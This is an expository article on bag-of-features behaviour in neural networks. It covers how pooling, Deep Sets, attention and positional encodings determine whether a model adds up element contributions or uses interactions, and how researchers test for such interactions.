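# Bag-of-features behaviour in neural networks

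## Bags, embeddings and pooling: how networks read sets and sequences

The sentences "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" contain the same words the same number of times, so a model that only counts words cannot tell them apart. Most neural networks receive more information than counts and could in principle tell the two apart, but on the inputs researchers have tested, some behave almost as if they only counted. This is called bag-of-features behaviour. The network takes in many elements (words, image patches, genes, the nodes of a graph) and reaches its answer, at least approximately, by adding up one contribution from each, without using how the elements relate to one another. The horse example comes from *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022), which tested whether CLIP, a model that matches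 images with captions, distinguishes the two sentences.

### Counting words and counting patches

The name comes from the bag-of-words model of text. The linguist Zellig Harris used the phrase in 1954, when he wrote that language is "not merely a bag of words". The model represents a text by how often each word of a fixed vocabulary occurs in it and ignores word order. With the vocabulary (eating, grass, horse, is, the), both sentences above become the count vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 2), while "the horse is eating" becomes (1, 0, 1, 1, 1). A simple classifier multiplies each count by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. This works well for sorting documents by topic, since an article full of "investors" and "shares" is probably about finance whatever the word order.

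Computer vision borrowed the idea from text search, but images have no ready-made words. Sivic and Zisserman (2003), in *Video Google*, used it to find every appearance of a chosen object in a video, and Csurka, Dance and colleagues (2004), in *Visual Categorization with Bags of Keypoints*, used it to sort images by the objects in them. Small patches are taken from many images, and each is described by a vector of numbers. A clustering algorithm groups similar vectors together, and each cluster serves as one "visual word". A new image is then represented by the number of its patches that fall into each cluster. If the visual words corresponded to wheels, windows, eyes and leaves (real clusters are seldom so tidy), a photograph of a parked car might become (2, 4, 0, 1). Cutting the photograph along the patch borders and rearranging the pieces would not change these counts. Zhang and colleagues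 (2007) call such models orderless because they keep the frequencies of features and discard their layout, but report that they had still proved effective at classifying objects.

### From counts to vectors

A neural network usually starts by turning each element into an embedding instead of working on counts directly. An embedding is a vector of numbers that training adjusts along with the rest of the network. The original transformer, the design behind today's language models, used 512 numbers for each word or word fragment. With only two numbers each, "horse" might be (3, 0), "eating" (1, 1) and "grass" (0, 2).

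Pooling combines many embeddings into one vector. Sum pooling adds them, so "horse eating grass" and "grass eating horse" both give (4, 3). Average pooling divides the sum by the number of elements. The order of the words can't be recovered from either result. Each word enters the sum once for every time it occurs, so the sum equals the count of "horse" times the vector of "horse", plus the count of "grass" times the vector of "grass", and likewise for every other word. The pooled vector can therefore be computed from the count vector of the older models, without the sentence itself, which makes a sum of embeddings a bag. Columbia University's *Neural Networks and Sequence Representation*, a lecture note on language processing, makes the same point with "Uncle Iroh ran to Zuko" and "Zuko ran to Uncle Iroh", which have the same average. Averaging also discards the length of the text. "Good"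 and "good good" have the same average, though the second has twice the sum.

The processing after pooling also matters. *Deep Sets* (Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues, 2017) proposed a general design for set inputs that embeds each element, adds the embeddings, and passes the sum through another network. In one test, networks had to add up a set of digits, a task well suited to a design that sums embeddings. They were trained on sets of at most ten digits and tested on sets of up to a hundred. On the larger sets, Deep Sets remained much more accurate than two kinds of recurrent network, which read the digits one after another.

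But the further network can do more than pass the total along. It might apply a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) uses ReLU(x + y) as its example of a function that can't be written as a function of x plus a function of y. Raising x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 when y is 0, but has no effect when y is −1. So a model can ignore order and still let one element change the effect of another, which is roughly what "interaction" means in this field. Much of the literature uses "bag" for models both with and without such interactions, which causes a good deal of confusion.

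### Tying a word to its place

An obvious repair for lost order is to give each position a vector too, and add it to the vector of whatever word stands there. Columbia University's note shows why this fails when a plain average comes next. Write e(w) for the embedding of a word and p(k) for the vector of position k. For a text of n words w₁ to wₙ,

average of [e(wₖ) + p(k)] = average of e(wₖ) + average of p(k).

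The first term on the right ignores word order, and the second is the same for every text of that length, so the average does not preserve which word was in which position. Multiplying each e(wₖ) + p(k) by a matrix before averaging does not help, because matrix multiplication distributes over addition and the average still splits into two such terms.

A nonlinearity before the average does help. Suppose each embedding is a single number, with "horse" = 2 and "grass" = 1, and position 2 has the value 0 and position 6 the value −2. The other four words of the horse-and-grass sentences keep their places, so only "horse" and "grass" matter.

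| | Position 2 | Position 6 | Plain sum | Sum after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the horse is eating the grass | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 | 2 |
| the grass is eating the horse | 1 + 0 = 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 1 | 1 |

The plain sums are equal, but applying a ReLU to each word before summing makes them differ, because "horse" then contributes something different in second place than in sixth.

This model distinguishes the two sentences, and still no word has any influence on what another word contributes. Columbia University's example is the swap of "like" for "hate". In "I like pizza, so I went to buy" the swap ought to change what comes next; in "I, like, don't love this movie" it ought to do something else entirely. Yet if the swap happens at position k, the average moves by

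(1/n) × [σ(e(hate) + p(k)) − σ(e(like) + p(k))],

where σ is the nonlinearity, and none of the surrounding words appears in the formula. Sensitivity to order, then, is no proof that a model relates its elements to one another. A second nonlinearity, after the average, makes the words interact. The lecture note doubts that even this gives a good model, since all the words still enter at once and with equal weight.

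### Attention as a weighted average

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer around self-attention, a different kind of pooling in which each element receives its own weighted average of all the elements, with weights that depend on what the elements are. The layer multiplies every embedding by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update one element, it takes the dot product of that element's query with every key, scales the results, and passes them through a softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their total so that they are positive and sum to 1. The output is the sum of the values, weighted by the softmax results.

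For example, a two-word input might contain "good", with value 4 and exponentiated score 3, and "the", with value 0 and exponentiated score 1. The weights are then 3/4 and 1/4, and the output is 3, all of it from "good". If "terrible", with value −4 and exponentiated score 3, replaces "the", both weights become 1/2 and the output falls to 0. "Good" now contributes 2 instead of 3, although its value, its score and the number of words are the same. Under average pooling, its weight would have been 1/2 in both cases.

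A transformer runs several of these attention heads side by side and stacks many layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, describes a rough division of labour in which attention moves information between positions and a small feed-forward network transforms each position by itself. Both add their results to a running vector, the residual stream, so the final vector is the sum of all the components' outputs. This sum runs over parts of the network, and a single attention head's term can already depend on every word in the input, so the sum does not make the model additive over the words in its input.

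Attention by itself ignores the order of its inputs. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) proves that if a transformer receives no positional signal, rearranging the input rearranges the outputs in the same way. The attention scores depend only on which words are present, and each layer preserves this symmetry. Averaging the outputs therefore makes the horse and the grass indistinguishable again, however much the words have interacted. To supply information about order, Vaswani and colleagues added positional encodings made of sine and cosine waves of different frequencies to the embeddings, and found that learned position vectors worked about equally well.

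The same addition failed with the plain average, but it works here because nonlinear operations come before the averaging. The query-key product multiplies one word-plus-position by another, and the softmax acts on the result, so a word's weight depends on its position. Another method, described in the lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025), rotates the vectors by an amount that depends on position, so that scores reflect the distance between two elements. The theorem assumes that every word can attend to every other, so it does not apply to most chatbots, in which a word attends only to itself and earlier words. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) points out that this restriction already breaks the symmetry, and that such models can train successfully with no positional encoding.

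### Logits and probes

The network multiplies its final vector by one more matrix to get a logit for each possible class or next word, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If a review classifier gives "positive" a logit of 1.5 and "negative" a logit of −0.5, the difference is 2 and the probability of "positive" is about 0.88. With two classes, the difference between the logits is the logarithm of the odds, and this is usually the right scale for testing whether contributions add up. Equal changes in the logit difference don't produce equal changes in probability. Increasing the difference from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but increasing it from 2 to 4 raises the probability only to 0.98.

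Researchers also study a network's intermediate vectors with linear probes, which Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict some property of the input from these vectors. For example, it could be trained to predict from a sentence's vector whether the horse or the grass is doing the eating. It must fail on a plain sum of word embeddings, because both sentences have the same vector. It may well succeed on a transformer's vectors, but that result is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues warn that a vector can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, likewise finds that it is not obvious what one can infer from a successful probe. Success shows that the vector contains more than a bag of words,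 but the network may still answer as if it had only the bag.

### Dividing a decision among its parts

Whether a network adds up separate contributions from its input elements matters for interpretability research, which tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs. This research often produces a list of how much each element contributed, and for an additive model that list is exact. If a review's score starts at 0.2, gains 2 for "good" and loses 1.5 for "slow", then deleting "slow" raises the score by 1.5, as it would in any other review containing the word.

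Popular tools produce lists of this kind for any model. LIME fits a simple linear model to how the output changes when parts of the input change. SHAP uses Shapley values, which average an element's effect over all the orders in which the elements could be added to the input. For example, a classifier might give "good" a score of 2, "not" a score of 0 and "not good" a score of −2. If "good" is added first, it contributes 2 and "not" then contributes −4. If "not" is added first, it contributes 0 and "good" then contributes −2. The averages are −2 for "not" and 0 for "good", which correctly sum to −2. But the 0 suggests that "good" had no effect, when it actually has a large effect that is positive on its own and negative when "not" is present.

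Gosiewska and Biecek (2019), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, warned of this problem for LIME, SHAP and similar methods. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, tested such tools on models whose correct attributions were known from their structure. Every tool eventually assigned importance wrongly, especially where features interacted.

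Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim about transformers. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, they prove that a transformer without positional encodings cannot represent an additive model of its words, except in trivial cases. Attention weights sum to 1, so if a text repeats a single word, averaging its identical values gives the same result whether the word occurs once or fifty times, but an additive model's score must grow with each repetition. They also trained ordinary transformers, with positional encodings, on artificial texts that averaged fifteen words and were labelled by an exactly additive rule. These transformers' scores stayed nearly constant however many times the word "perfect" was repeated, while small fully connected networks learned the rule.

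Taken alone, that test is a little unfair, since random fifteen-word texts almost never consist of one word repeated. But additive models also failed to fit the transformers' outputs on a dataset of input sequences. A model that gives each word two numbers, one for its own effect and one for its weight relative to the other words, fit much better. The proof relies on texts varying in length. Among texts of one fixed length, a head that spreads its attention evenly computes a sum divided by a constant, and the proof does not rule out a transformer acting additively. The architecture therefore doesn't determine whether a transformer acts additively on such texts, and one has to examine the trained network.

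High accuracy also doesn't show that a network uses word order. *Deep Learning Based Text Classification* (2020), a review of the field, reports that the deep averaging network, which averages word embeddings and passes the result through a few layers, outperformed more sophisticated models designed to learn how the words of a text combine. Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words of the captions in two standard image collections, and most of the models they tested matched captions to images only marginally worse than before. In ordinary photographs of horses and grass, the horse is nearly always the one eating, so a model can usually find the right caption without using the order of its words.

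## What it means to add up elements and ignore interactions

An additive model gives each element one fixed number and adds the numbers up. For an input S, in which the same element may occur more than once, its output is

f(S) = b + Σ φ(x),

where the sum runs over every x in S, φ(x) is the contribution of element x, and the constant b is the output for an empty input. Xie and Tong (2025), in *Advances in Set Function Learning*, a survey of models that take sets as input, give the total cost of a set of products as an example. Each product contributes its price times its quantity, and b is zero. Price and quantity multiply, but both belong to the same product. So φ may be as complicated as one likes, even a deep network, provided it takes one element at a time. A discount for buying a printer together with its ink would break the model, because the ink's contribution would then depend on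 whether the printer is in the basket.

An element's contribution may also depend on its position. *Order Matters* (Vinyals, Bengio and Kudlur, 2015) turns "I like cats" into the set {(I, 1), (like, 2), (cats, 3)}, which preserves the word order even if the pairs are shuffled. If each pair counts as an element, φ can give "cats" a different value in third position than in first. The post-ReLU sum that separated the two horse-and-grass sentences was additive over word-position pairs.

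### Interactions and their order

The interaction between two elements i and j is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects leave out:

I(i, j) = f({i, j}) − f({i}) − f({j}) + f(∅).

The last term, the output for an empty input, adds back a base score that the other terms subtract once too often. In an additive model everything cancels and I(i, j) is 0. In the classifier that scored "good" at 2, "not" at 0 and "not good" at −2, with 0 for an empty text, the interaction is −2 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −4. Shapley values assign half of that to each word, which is why "good" received 2 − 2 = 0.

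Pairs are not the whole story. Suppose a model outputs 1 when "not", "too" and "bad" all occur and 0 otherwise. Every pair scores 0, so every pairwise interaction is 0, and yet the model is plainly not additive. The three-way interaction picks this up:

f({i, j, k}) − f({i, j}) − f({i, k}) − f({j, k}) + f({i}) + f({j}) + f({k}) − f(∅) = 1.

The same alternation of signs gives an interaction of any order:

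I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) f(T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where |S| is the number of elements in S and also the order of the interaction. For a single element the formula gives its separate effect, and for the empty set it gives b. Adding up I over all the subsets of an input returns f exactly, so a model is additive precisely when every term of order two or higher is zero. Twenty words already have more than a million subsets, so in practice researchers estimate interactions from samples.

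### Why no sum can detect a repeat

Consider the task of outputting 1 when two elements are the same and 0 when they differ. No additive model can do it. For any two elements A and B,

f({A, A}) + f({B, B}) = [b + 2φ(A)] + [b + 2φ(B)] = 2[b + φ(A) + φ(B)] = 2f({A, B}).

The mixed pair's score is always the average of the two repeated pairs' scores, so if both repeated pairs score 1, the mixed pair does too. Adding a threshold doesn't help, because if both repeated pairs reach it, the mixed pair must reach it too.

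Information about position doesn't rescue the model. If each element has one contribution in first place and another in second, then

f(A, A) + f(B, B) = f(A, B) + f(B, A),

because each side contains A once in each place and B once in each place. When both repeated pairs score 1, the two mixed pairs total 2, and at least one of them must score 1 or more. The task is hard for a sum because A and B carry no evidence by themselves. Each occurs as often in repeated pairs as in mixed ones, and only the relation between the two places settles the answer.

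### What a network can recover from a sum

Since Deep Sets also adds up embeddings, one might expect it to fail at this task too. But it applies a further network, usually written ρ, to the total. Zaheer and colleagues proved that this makes a very large difference. If the elements come from a countable universe, meaning that one can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, as with the words of a vocabulary, then a function of sets is order-insensitive if and only if it has the form

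f(X) = ρ(Σ φ(x)).

A function of this form ignores order because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. To show the converse, that any function of a set can be written in this form, let c(x) be the number assigned to element x and set φ(x) = 4^(−c(x)). The set containing elements 1 and 3 then has the sum 1/4 + 1/64, which is 0.101 in base 4, with a 1 in the place of each member. Different sets have different sums, so ρ can map each sum to the right output.

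This code fails when elements repeat, as Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues point out in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (2019). Four copies of element 2 give 4 × 1/16 = 1/4, the same as one copy of element 1. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) extends the theorem to collections with repeats, provided their size has a limit. If the limit is nine elements, for example, each decimal place can hold the count of one element. If A is 0.1 and B is 0.01, then {A, A} gives 0.2, {B, B} gives 0.02 and {A, B} gives 0.11.

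One-hot embeddings give each element its own coordinate, which makes this easier to see. Let A be (1, 0) and B be (0, 1), and let ρ(u, v) = ReLU(u − 1) + ReLU(v − 1).

| Input | Sum of embeddings | Output of ρ |
|---|---|---|
| {A, A} | (2, 0) | 1 |
| {B, B} | (0, 2) | 1 |
| {A, B} | (1, 1) | 0 |

The network has detected the repeat from a plain sum, although no additive model can detect it. A network can therefore sum embeddings without ignoring interactions. The sum discards the order of the elements but can still contain a full record of which ones occurred together, and ρ can compute any function of that record. Zaheer and colleagues work through cases with products. If φ(x) = (x, x²), the sum contains u = x + y and v = x² + y², so xy = (u² − v)/2. For 3 and 5, that is (64 − 34)/2 = 15.

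Everything depends on what φ puts into the sum. If it leaves numbers as they are, {1, 4} and {2, 3} both give 5, and no ρ can separate them afterwards. A layer of ReLUs without constant terms is no better here, because on positive numbers it only multiplies by a constant; subtracting 3 before the ReLU gives 1 for {1, 4} and 0 for {2, 3}. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) adds that no encoding at all can do the same for an average or a maximum. An average gives {A, B} and {A, A, B, B} the same vector, and a maximum does so for {A, B} and {A, A, B}. When elements are varied and seldom repeat, though, an average loses nothing that a sum would have kept, according to *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*

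### How wide the sum must be

The trick with base-4 digits packs a whole set into one number, but it is mostly not useful. Wagstaff and colleagues show that for some functions on sets of rational numbers, a one-number sum works only if φ is discontinuous at every point. Neural networks compute continuous functions, so they cannot compute such a φ. The practical question is therefore how many coordinates the sum needs when φ and ρ are both continuous.

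One coordinate is too few to detect whether two real numbers are equal if φ is continuous. Such a φ takes every value between φ(0) and φ(1), so some number m has φ(m) = [φ(0) + φ(1)]/2. The φ values of {m, m} and {0, 1} then have the same sum, so ρ must give both pairs the same output, although only the first contains a repeat. Two coordinates are enough because, with u and v as above, the squared difference of the two numbers is 2v − u², which is zero exactly when they are equal.

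Wagstaff and colleagues prove more generally that, for inputs of up to M real numbers, a sum with M coordinates can represent every continuous order-insensitive function, but a sum with fewer cannot represent them all. Even the maximum requires M coordinates. If ρ could compute the largest number from a sum with fewer, one could subtract that number's φ from the sum, compute the largest of the remaining numbers, and repeat until the whole set was known. The sum would then encode M independent real numbers continuously and without loss in fewer than M coordinates, which is impossible. M coordinates are enough because the sums of x, x², and so on up to x^M determine the coefficients of a polynomial whose roots are the M original numbers.

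These results concern exact representation, but a good approximation may be enough in practice. A single coordinate can approximate the maximum well. With φ(x) = e^(αx) and ρ(u) = log(u)/α, it gives 5.13 for the set {3, 5} when α is 1, and 5.0008 when α is 3. But *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021) proves that some functions cannot even be approximated when the sum has too few coordinates. The function in its proof is constant along the line where two inputs are equal, as is a repeat detector.

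Real embeddings have many coordinates per element. Handling each coordinate separately recovers all the colours and all the shapes in a scene but loses which colour went with which shape, so a red square with a blue circle gives the same sum as a red circle with a blue square. Earlier constructions preserved the pairing by using polynomials in all the coordinates at once, but the required width grew very quickly, reaching about 138 billion for 20 elements of 20 coordinates each. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Width Is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-Dimensional Features*, proved that a width of at most N⁴D² suffices for N elements of D coordinates, or 64 million in this example, and that their construction needs at least ND, or 400. *Universal Representation of Permutation-Invariant Functions on Vectors and Tensors* (2023) needs a width of only 2ND, or 800, but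 its guarantee covers only a dense subset of inputs, meaning one that comes arbitrarily close to every input.

All of this concerns whether the sum preserves the information, not how hard it is for ρ to extract it. Wang and colleagues leave the second question open and warn that ρ may have to be very complex. Vinyals and colleagues were already sceptical of the whole approach in 2015. They argued that the memory needed to encode a set should grow with the set, while a sum of embeddings stays the same size.

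### Deleting from an average

An average is a sum divided by the number of elements, so adding or deleting one element changes how much each of the others contributes. Suppose a model averages word scores, with 0 for "the", 4 for "good" and 2 for "fun". The table shows two tests for an interaction between "good" and "fun", one that deletes words and one that replaces them with a filler word that scores 0.

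| Words left from "the good fun" | After deletion | After replacement |
|---|---|---|
| all three | 2 | 2 |
| without "fun" | 2 | 4/3 |
| without "good" | 1 | 2/3 |
| without either | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | 2 − 2 − 1 + 0 = −1 | 2 − 4/3 − 2/3 + 0 = 0 |

Deleting "fun" raises the weight of each remaining word from a third to a half. This exactly offsets the loss of "fun", so the word seems to contribute nothing when "good" is present. Replacing "fun" keeps the length at three, so the model divides by a constant and is additive. Both calculations are correct, because an average is additive among inputs of one length but has interactions across lengths. An experimenter who deletes elements will therefore find interactions that have nothing to do with what the elements mean.

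### Competition for attention

Softmax attention produces interactions even at a fixed length, as "good" showed when it lost weight to "terrible". Their size is easy to work out in SLALOM, the two-number model that Leemann and colleagues fitted to transformers' outputs. It gives each word t a value v(t) and an importance s(t):

f = Σ αᵢ v(tᵢ), where αᵢ = e^s(tᵢ) / Σ e^s(tⱼ).

This example keeps the values from "the good fun", sets e^s to 3 for "good" and "fun" and 1 for "the", and uses "the" as the filler. In two-word texts, "the the" scores 0, "good the" scores 3, "the fun" scores 1.5, and "good fun" scores 3. The interaction is 3 − 3 − 1.5 + 0 = −1.5, even though no word was deleted. "Fun" adds 1.5 beside "the" but nothing beside "good", because it takes weight away from "good", which lowers the score by as much as the value of "fun" raises it.

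So even a single attention layer is not additive, except in special cases. Leemann and colleagues' impossibility proof, which compares texts of different lengths, also covers additive models in which contributions depend on position, and it extends to stacks of layers. The exceptions are functions that are constant or depend only on the first word. Leemann and colleagues also tested how well simple models predict a transformer's output after up to ten random words are removed. SLALOM's error was up to 70 per cent lower than its closest competitor's.

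If all importances are equal, all weights are equal and the competition disappears. *Set Transformer* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a query of zero, which gives every key a score of zero. The softmax then assigns each of n elements a weight of 1/n, so the output is the average. The paper also shows that the same block can compute a plain sum if one replaces the softmax with a function that equals 1 at zero. Softmax attention can't compute this sum because normalisation requires its weights to total 1.

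### Attention between elements before pooling

Competition is a rather crude interaction, since each word affects the others only by taking a share of the weight. The Set Transformer was an attempt to learn richer interactions among the elements of a set. Deep Sets uses φ to process each element in isolation. The Set Transformer replaces φ with self-attention, without positional encodings, so each element's vector reflects the other elements before pooling. One layer captures pairwise interactions, and further layers build higher-order ones. A final attention step with learned queries replaces the sum or average.

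Comparing all pairs of n elements takes time proportional to n². The design therefore has a faster version in which a small number m of learned vectors, called inducing points, first gather information from the set and then pass it back to the elements. This takes time proportional to nm.

Lee and colleagues tested the design on a harder task related to repeat detection. The network received six to ten images of handwritten characters and had to count the different characters among them. No two images of a character are identical, and the test characters had not occurred in training, so the network could not use one-hot counting.

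| Processing of elements | Pooling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| each in isolation | average | 43.8% |
| each in isolation | attention | 45.7% |
| attention between elements | average | 56.6% |
| attention between elements | attention | 60.4% |

Most of the gain came from attention between images. Attention in the pooling step alone, where images affect each other only through their relative weights, added about two points. Even a network with a single inducing point, through which all information about the other images had to pass, did better than both networks that processed images in isolation.

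The pooling step mattered more when the task was to find four clusters in a set of images, probably because it has to produce four outputs that depend on one another. In recognising three-dimensional shapes from 5,000 surface points, plain pooling reached 89.3 per cent accuracy and the full Set Transformer 87.8. Lee and colleagues suggest that so many points contain enough information to make complex interactions unnecessary.

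Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025), in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, explain why attention suits pairwise relations. They study linear self-attention, which omits the softmax and so has no competition for weight. Their target functions assign to element i the total

yᵢ = Σ g(xᵢ, xⱼ) w(xⱼ), summed over all j,

where g measures how strongly xⱼ affects xᵢ, and w is the form the effect takes. One layer can represent any such function exactly if the embedding has as many coordinates as there are possible elements. The number of parameters does not depend on the length L of the input, whereas a linear fully connected network needs a number that grows with L².

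Repeat detection fits this form. Let g be 1 when two elements are equal and 0 otherwise, and let w always be 1. Then yᵢ counts the elements equal to element i, including itself. For {A, A} the two counts are 2 and 2, and for {A, B} they are 1 and 1. Adding the two counts, subtracting 2 and halving the result gives 1 for a repeat and 0 for two different elements. The elements interact before the sum, in the product of query and key, and everything after that can be additive.

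Ustaomeroglu and Qu also prove that training finds such a solution if the data are free of noise, the target has this form, and the elements occur in sufficiently varied combinations. If two elements always appear together in equal numbers, for example, no one can tell from the data which of them is responsible for an effect. In a simulation with 20 moving agents, the layer learned to predict each agent's penalties for collisions with almost no error, and it stayed accurate with as few as 2 agents and as many as 40.

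They propose HyperAttention for relations among three elements at once. It scores triples instead of pairs. In one-layer language models with the same number of parameters, it lowered perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word, from 62.3 to 51.3. The improvement is large, but the comparison somewhat favours HyperAttention because its computation grows with the cube of the text's length instead of the square.

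### What an architecture allows and what training produces

Most of these theorems concern what a network could compute with some setting of its parameters. In that sense, average pooling is enough to count different characters. An average loses the number of elements, but *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* shows that it can preserve their proportions, and the answer is the number of characters whose proportion is above zero. But the network with average pooling was right 44 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for the full Set Transformer. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to underfitting by the pooling networks. Vinyals and colleagues cite a similar case from machine translation. A recurrent network can in principle represent the same functions whether it reads a sentence forwards or backwards, but reversing the English input raised one network's BLEU score, a measure of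 agreement with human translations, by 5 points.

A network whose architecture allows interactions can still be additive on every input tested. Suppose a Deep Sets network has b = 0 and ρ = ReLU, and the total is positive on all of those inputs. The ReLU then changes nothing, so the network is exactly additive on them, although a negative total would reveal interactions. Bag-of-features behaviour is therefore a property of a trained network together with a set of inputs.

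### Logits, probabilities and decisions

Whether a network is additive also depends on the scale used to measure its output. For example, a classifier might have a base logit of −4 and two elements that each add 2 to the logit.

| Elements present | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| neither | −4 | 0.018 |
| one of them | −2 | 0.119 |
| both | 0 | 0.500 |
| Interaction | 0 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 0 | 0.500 − 0.119 − 0.119 + 0.018 = 0.28 |

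The two elements are independent in logits. In probability they seem to reinforce each other, since the first adds about 10 percentage points and the second adds 38. If the base logit is 0 instead, the interaction in probability becomes −0.28, even though the elements are still independent in logits.

A yes-or-no decision makes the sum of two elements look even more like an interaction. If the classifier outputs "yes" whenever the probability is at least 0.4, neither element is enough alone but the two together are, which looks like a rule that requires the combination. Logits suit most classifiers because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so their contributions to the log-odds add. The scale is still a choice, so a claim that a network ignores interactions is incomplete unless the scale is specified.

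Repeat detection is unusual because no increasing change of output scale can make it additive. In an additive model, the score of the mixed pair {A, B} lies between the scores of the repeated pairs {A, A} and {B, B}, or equals both, and any increasing change of scale preserves this order. A network that ranks both repeated pairs above the mixed pair is therefore using an interaction, whether we look at its logits, its probabilities or only its ranking of the three pairs.

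## Measuring interactions in a trained network

Researchers cannot look up a trained network's interaction terms in a formula, so they change something and compare the results. They remove parts of the input, strip the interactions from the network's outputs, train a simpler model on the same data, or disable the parts of the network through which elements affect one another.

| Test | What stays fixed | What one compares | What the result can rule out |
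|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | the network and the rest of the input | the joint effect of two elements and the sum of their separate effects | a difference rules out an additive model |
| Additive projection | the network and the test data | the network's accuracy and that of its closest additive model | a drop rules out an additive model; no drop rules out interactions as the source of the accuracy |
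| Additive baseline | the training and test data | two separately trained models | equal accuracy rules out that the task, as tested, needs interactions |
| Communication ablation | the trained weights, or the data and the rest of the design | accuracy with and without exchange between elements | no drop rules out that the accuracy depends on the disabled part |

### Removing elements singly and together

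Suppose a network outputs 0.2 when elements A and B are both absent, 1.2 with A alone, 0.9 with B alone and 1.9 with both. Separately, A adds 1.0 and B adds 0.7, for a total of 1.7. Together they also add 1.9 − 0.2 = 1.7, so the interaction is 0. If the output with both were 3.4 instead, they would add 3.2 together, and the interaction would be 3.2 − 1.7 = 1.5.

Real inputs contain other elements as well. If R stands for the elements that remain in place throughout, the interaction is

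I(A, B | R) = f(R with A and B) − f(R with A) − f(R with B) + f(R).

In an additive model, the interaction is 0 for every background R, so a single clear exception refutes additivity. A result of 0 is much weaker evidence for additivity, because it covers only one pair and one background. For example, in the model that outputs 1 when "not", "too" and "bad" all occur, the interaction between "not" and "bad" is 0 if "too" is absent and 1 if it is present.

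*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Replacing "never" with a placeholder changes a sentiment classifier's score from positive to negative, because "never" and "fails" are positive only as a pair. A and B can also be whole sentences or regions of an image. Using larger units requires fewer comparisons but misses any interactions inside a unit.

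### The closest additive model

Instead of testing pairs one by one, one can compute the additive projection, the additive model that best approximates the network's outputs, and see how much accuracy is left. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, developed a way to do this for classifiers that take a text and an image. Their method, EMAP, treats the whole text as one element and the whole image as the other. It runs the network on every combination of N texts and N images, including mismatched ones, and replaces the score of text t with image v by

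average score of t over all images + average score of v over all texts − overall average.

Hessel and Lee prove that, of all sums of a text score and an image score, the projection has the lowest squared error against the network's outputs over all N² text-image combinations. If the network is already additive, the projection reproduces it exactly.

A small matching task shows what the projection removes. The network should output 1 when the caption names the animal in the picture and 0 otherwise.

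| | Picture of a cat | Picture of a dog | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a cat" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "a dog" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each of the four projected scores is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the projection does no better than chance, although the network was always correct.

Hessel and Lee first checked that EMAP lowers accuracy on tasks that require combining text and image. They built an artificial task that depends on the product of "text" and "image" features, and also used VQA2 and GQA, two sets of questions about pictures that were balanced with the aim that neither the question nor the picture alone would be enough to answer. For both sets they used LXMERT, a transformer that processes text and images jointly. They then tested seven tasks without such balancing, most of them about social media posts. Two of these, both on Twitter posts, are in the table.

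| Task | Full model | Projection | Constant or random answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial product task | 99.0 | 53.8 | 50.0 |
| VQA2 | 70.3 | 40.5 | 23.4 |
| GQA | 60.3 | 41.0 | 18.1 |
| Sentiment of posts | 80.9 | 80.7 | 66.2 |
| How a post's text and image relate | 53.4 | 51.0 | 17.2 |

The figures show the percentage of correct answers, except in the last row, which gives a weighted F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. LXMERT clearly used interactions on VQA2 and GQA, although its projections still did far better than a constant answer. On six of the seven unbalanced tasks, the projection scored almost the same as the full model and gave the same label in more than 95 per cent of cases.

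These models may still have contained interactions. EMAP removes only those between text and image, so the words of a caption can still interact with each other within the text score. Text and image can also interact without changing any decision. Suppose a network outputs 1 if the caption mentions a storm and the picture shows a boat, and 0 otherwise. The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The projected scores are 0.75 when both are present, 0.25 when one is, and −0.25 when neither is, so a threshold of 0.5 still gives the right answer every time. Detecting such interactions requires comparing the scores as well as the accuracy.

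With one yes-or-no feature on each side, there are sixteen possible rules. Hessel and Lee point out that additive scores with a threshold, as in the storm example, can fit all of them except "the two match" and "the two differ". But when they sampled more than five million random logical rules with three features on each side, they found none that an additive model fitted perfectly.

A task can also require both text and image without requiring an interaction between them. *MIBench* (2026), a test of models that handle images and text, separates tasks solvable with only the image or only the text from tasks with complementary cues in both. But a model can combine complementary cues by adding their contributions, as long as neither cue changes what the other means.

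### Training a simpler model for comparison

A third approach trains an additive model on the same data and compares its accuracy with the network's. Examples include comparisons with BagNets, which are image classifiers that add up evidence from small patches, and with additive models of gene effects. If the additive model is as accurate as the network, a sum is enough for the task as tested. The network may still be computing something other than a sum, because different rules can give the same answers on the same data.

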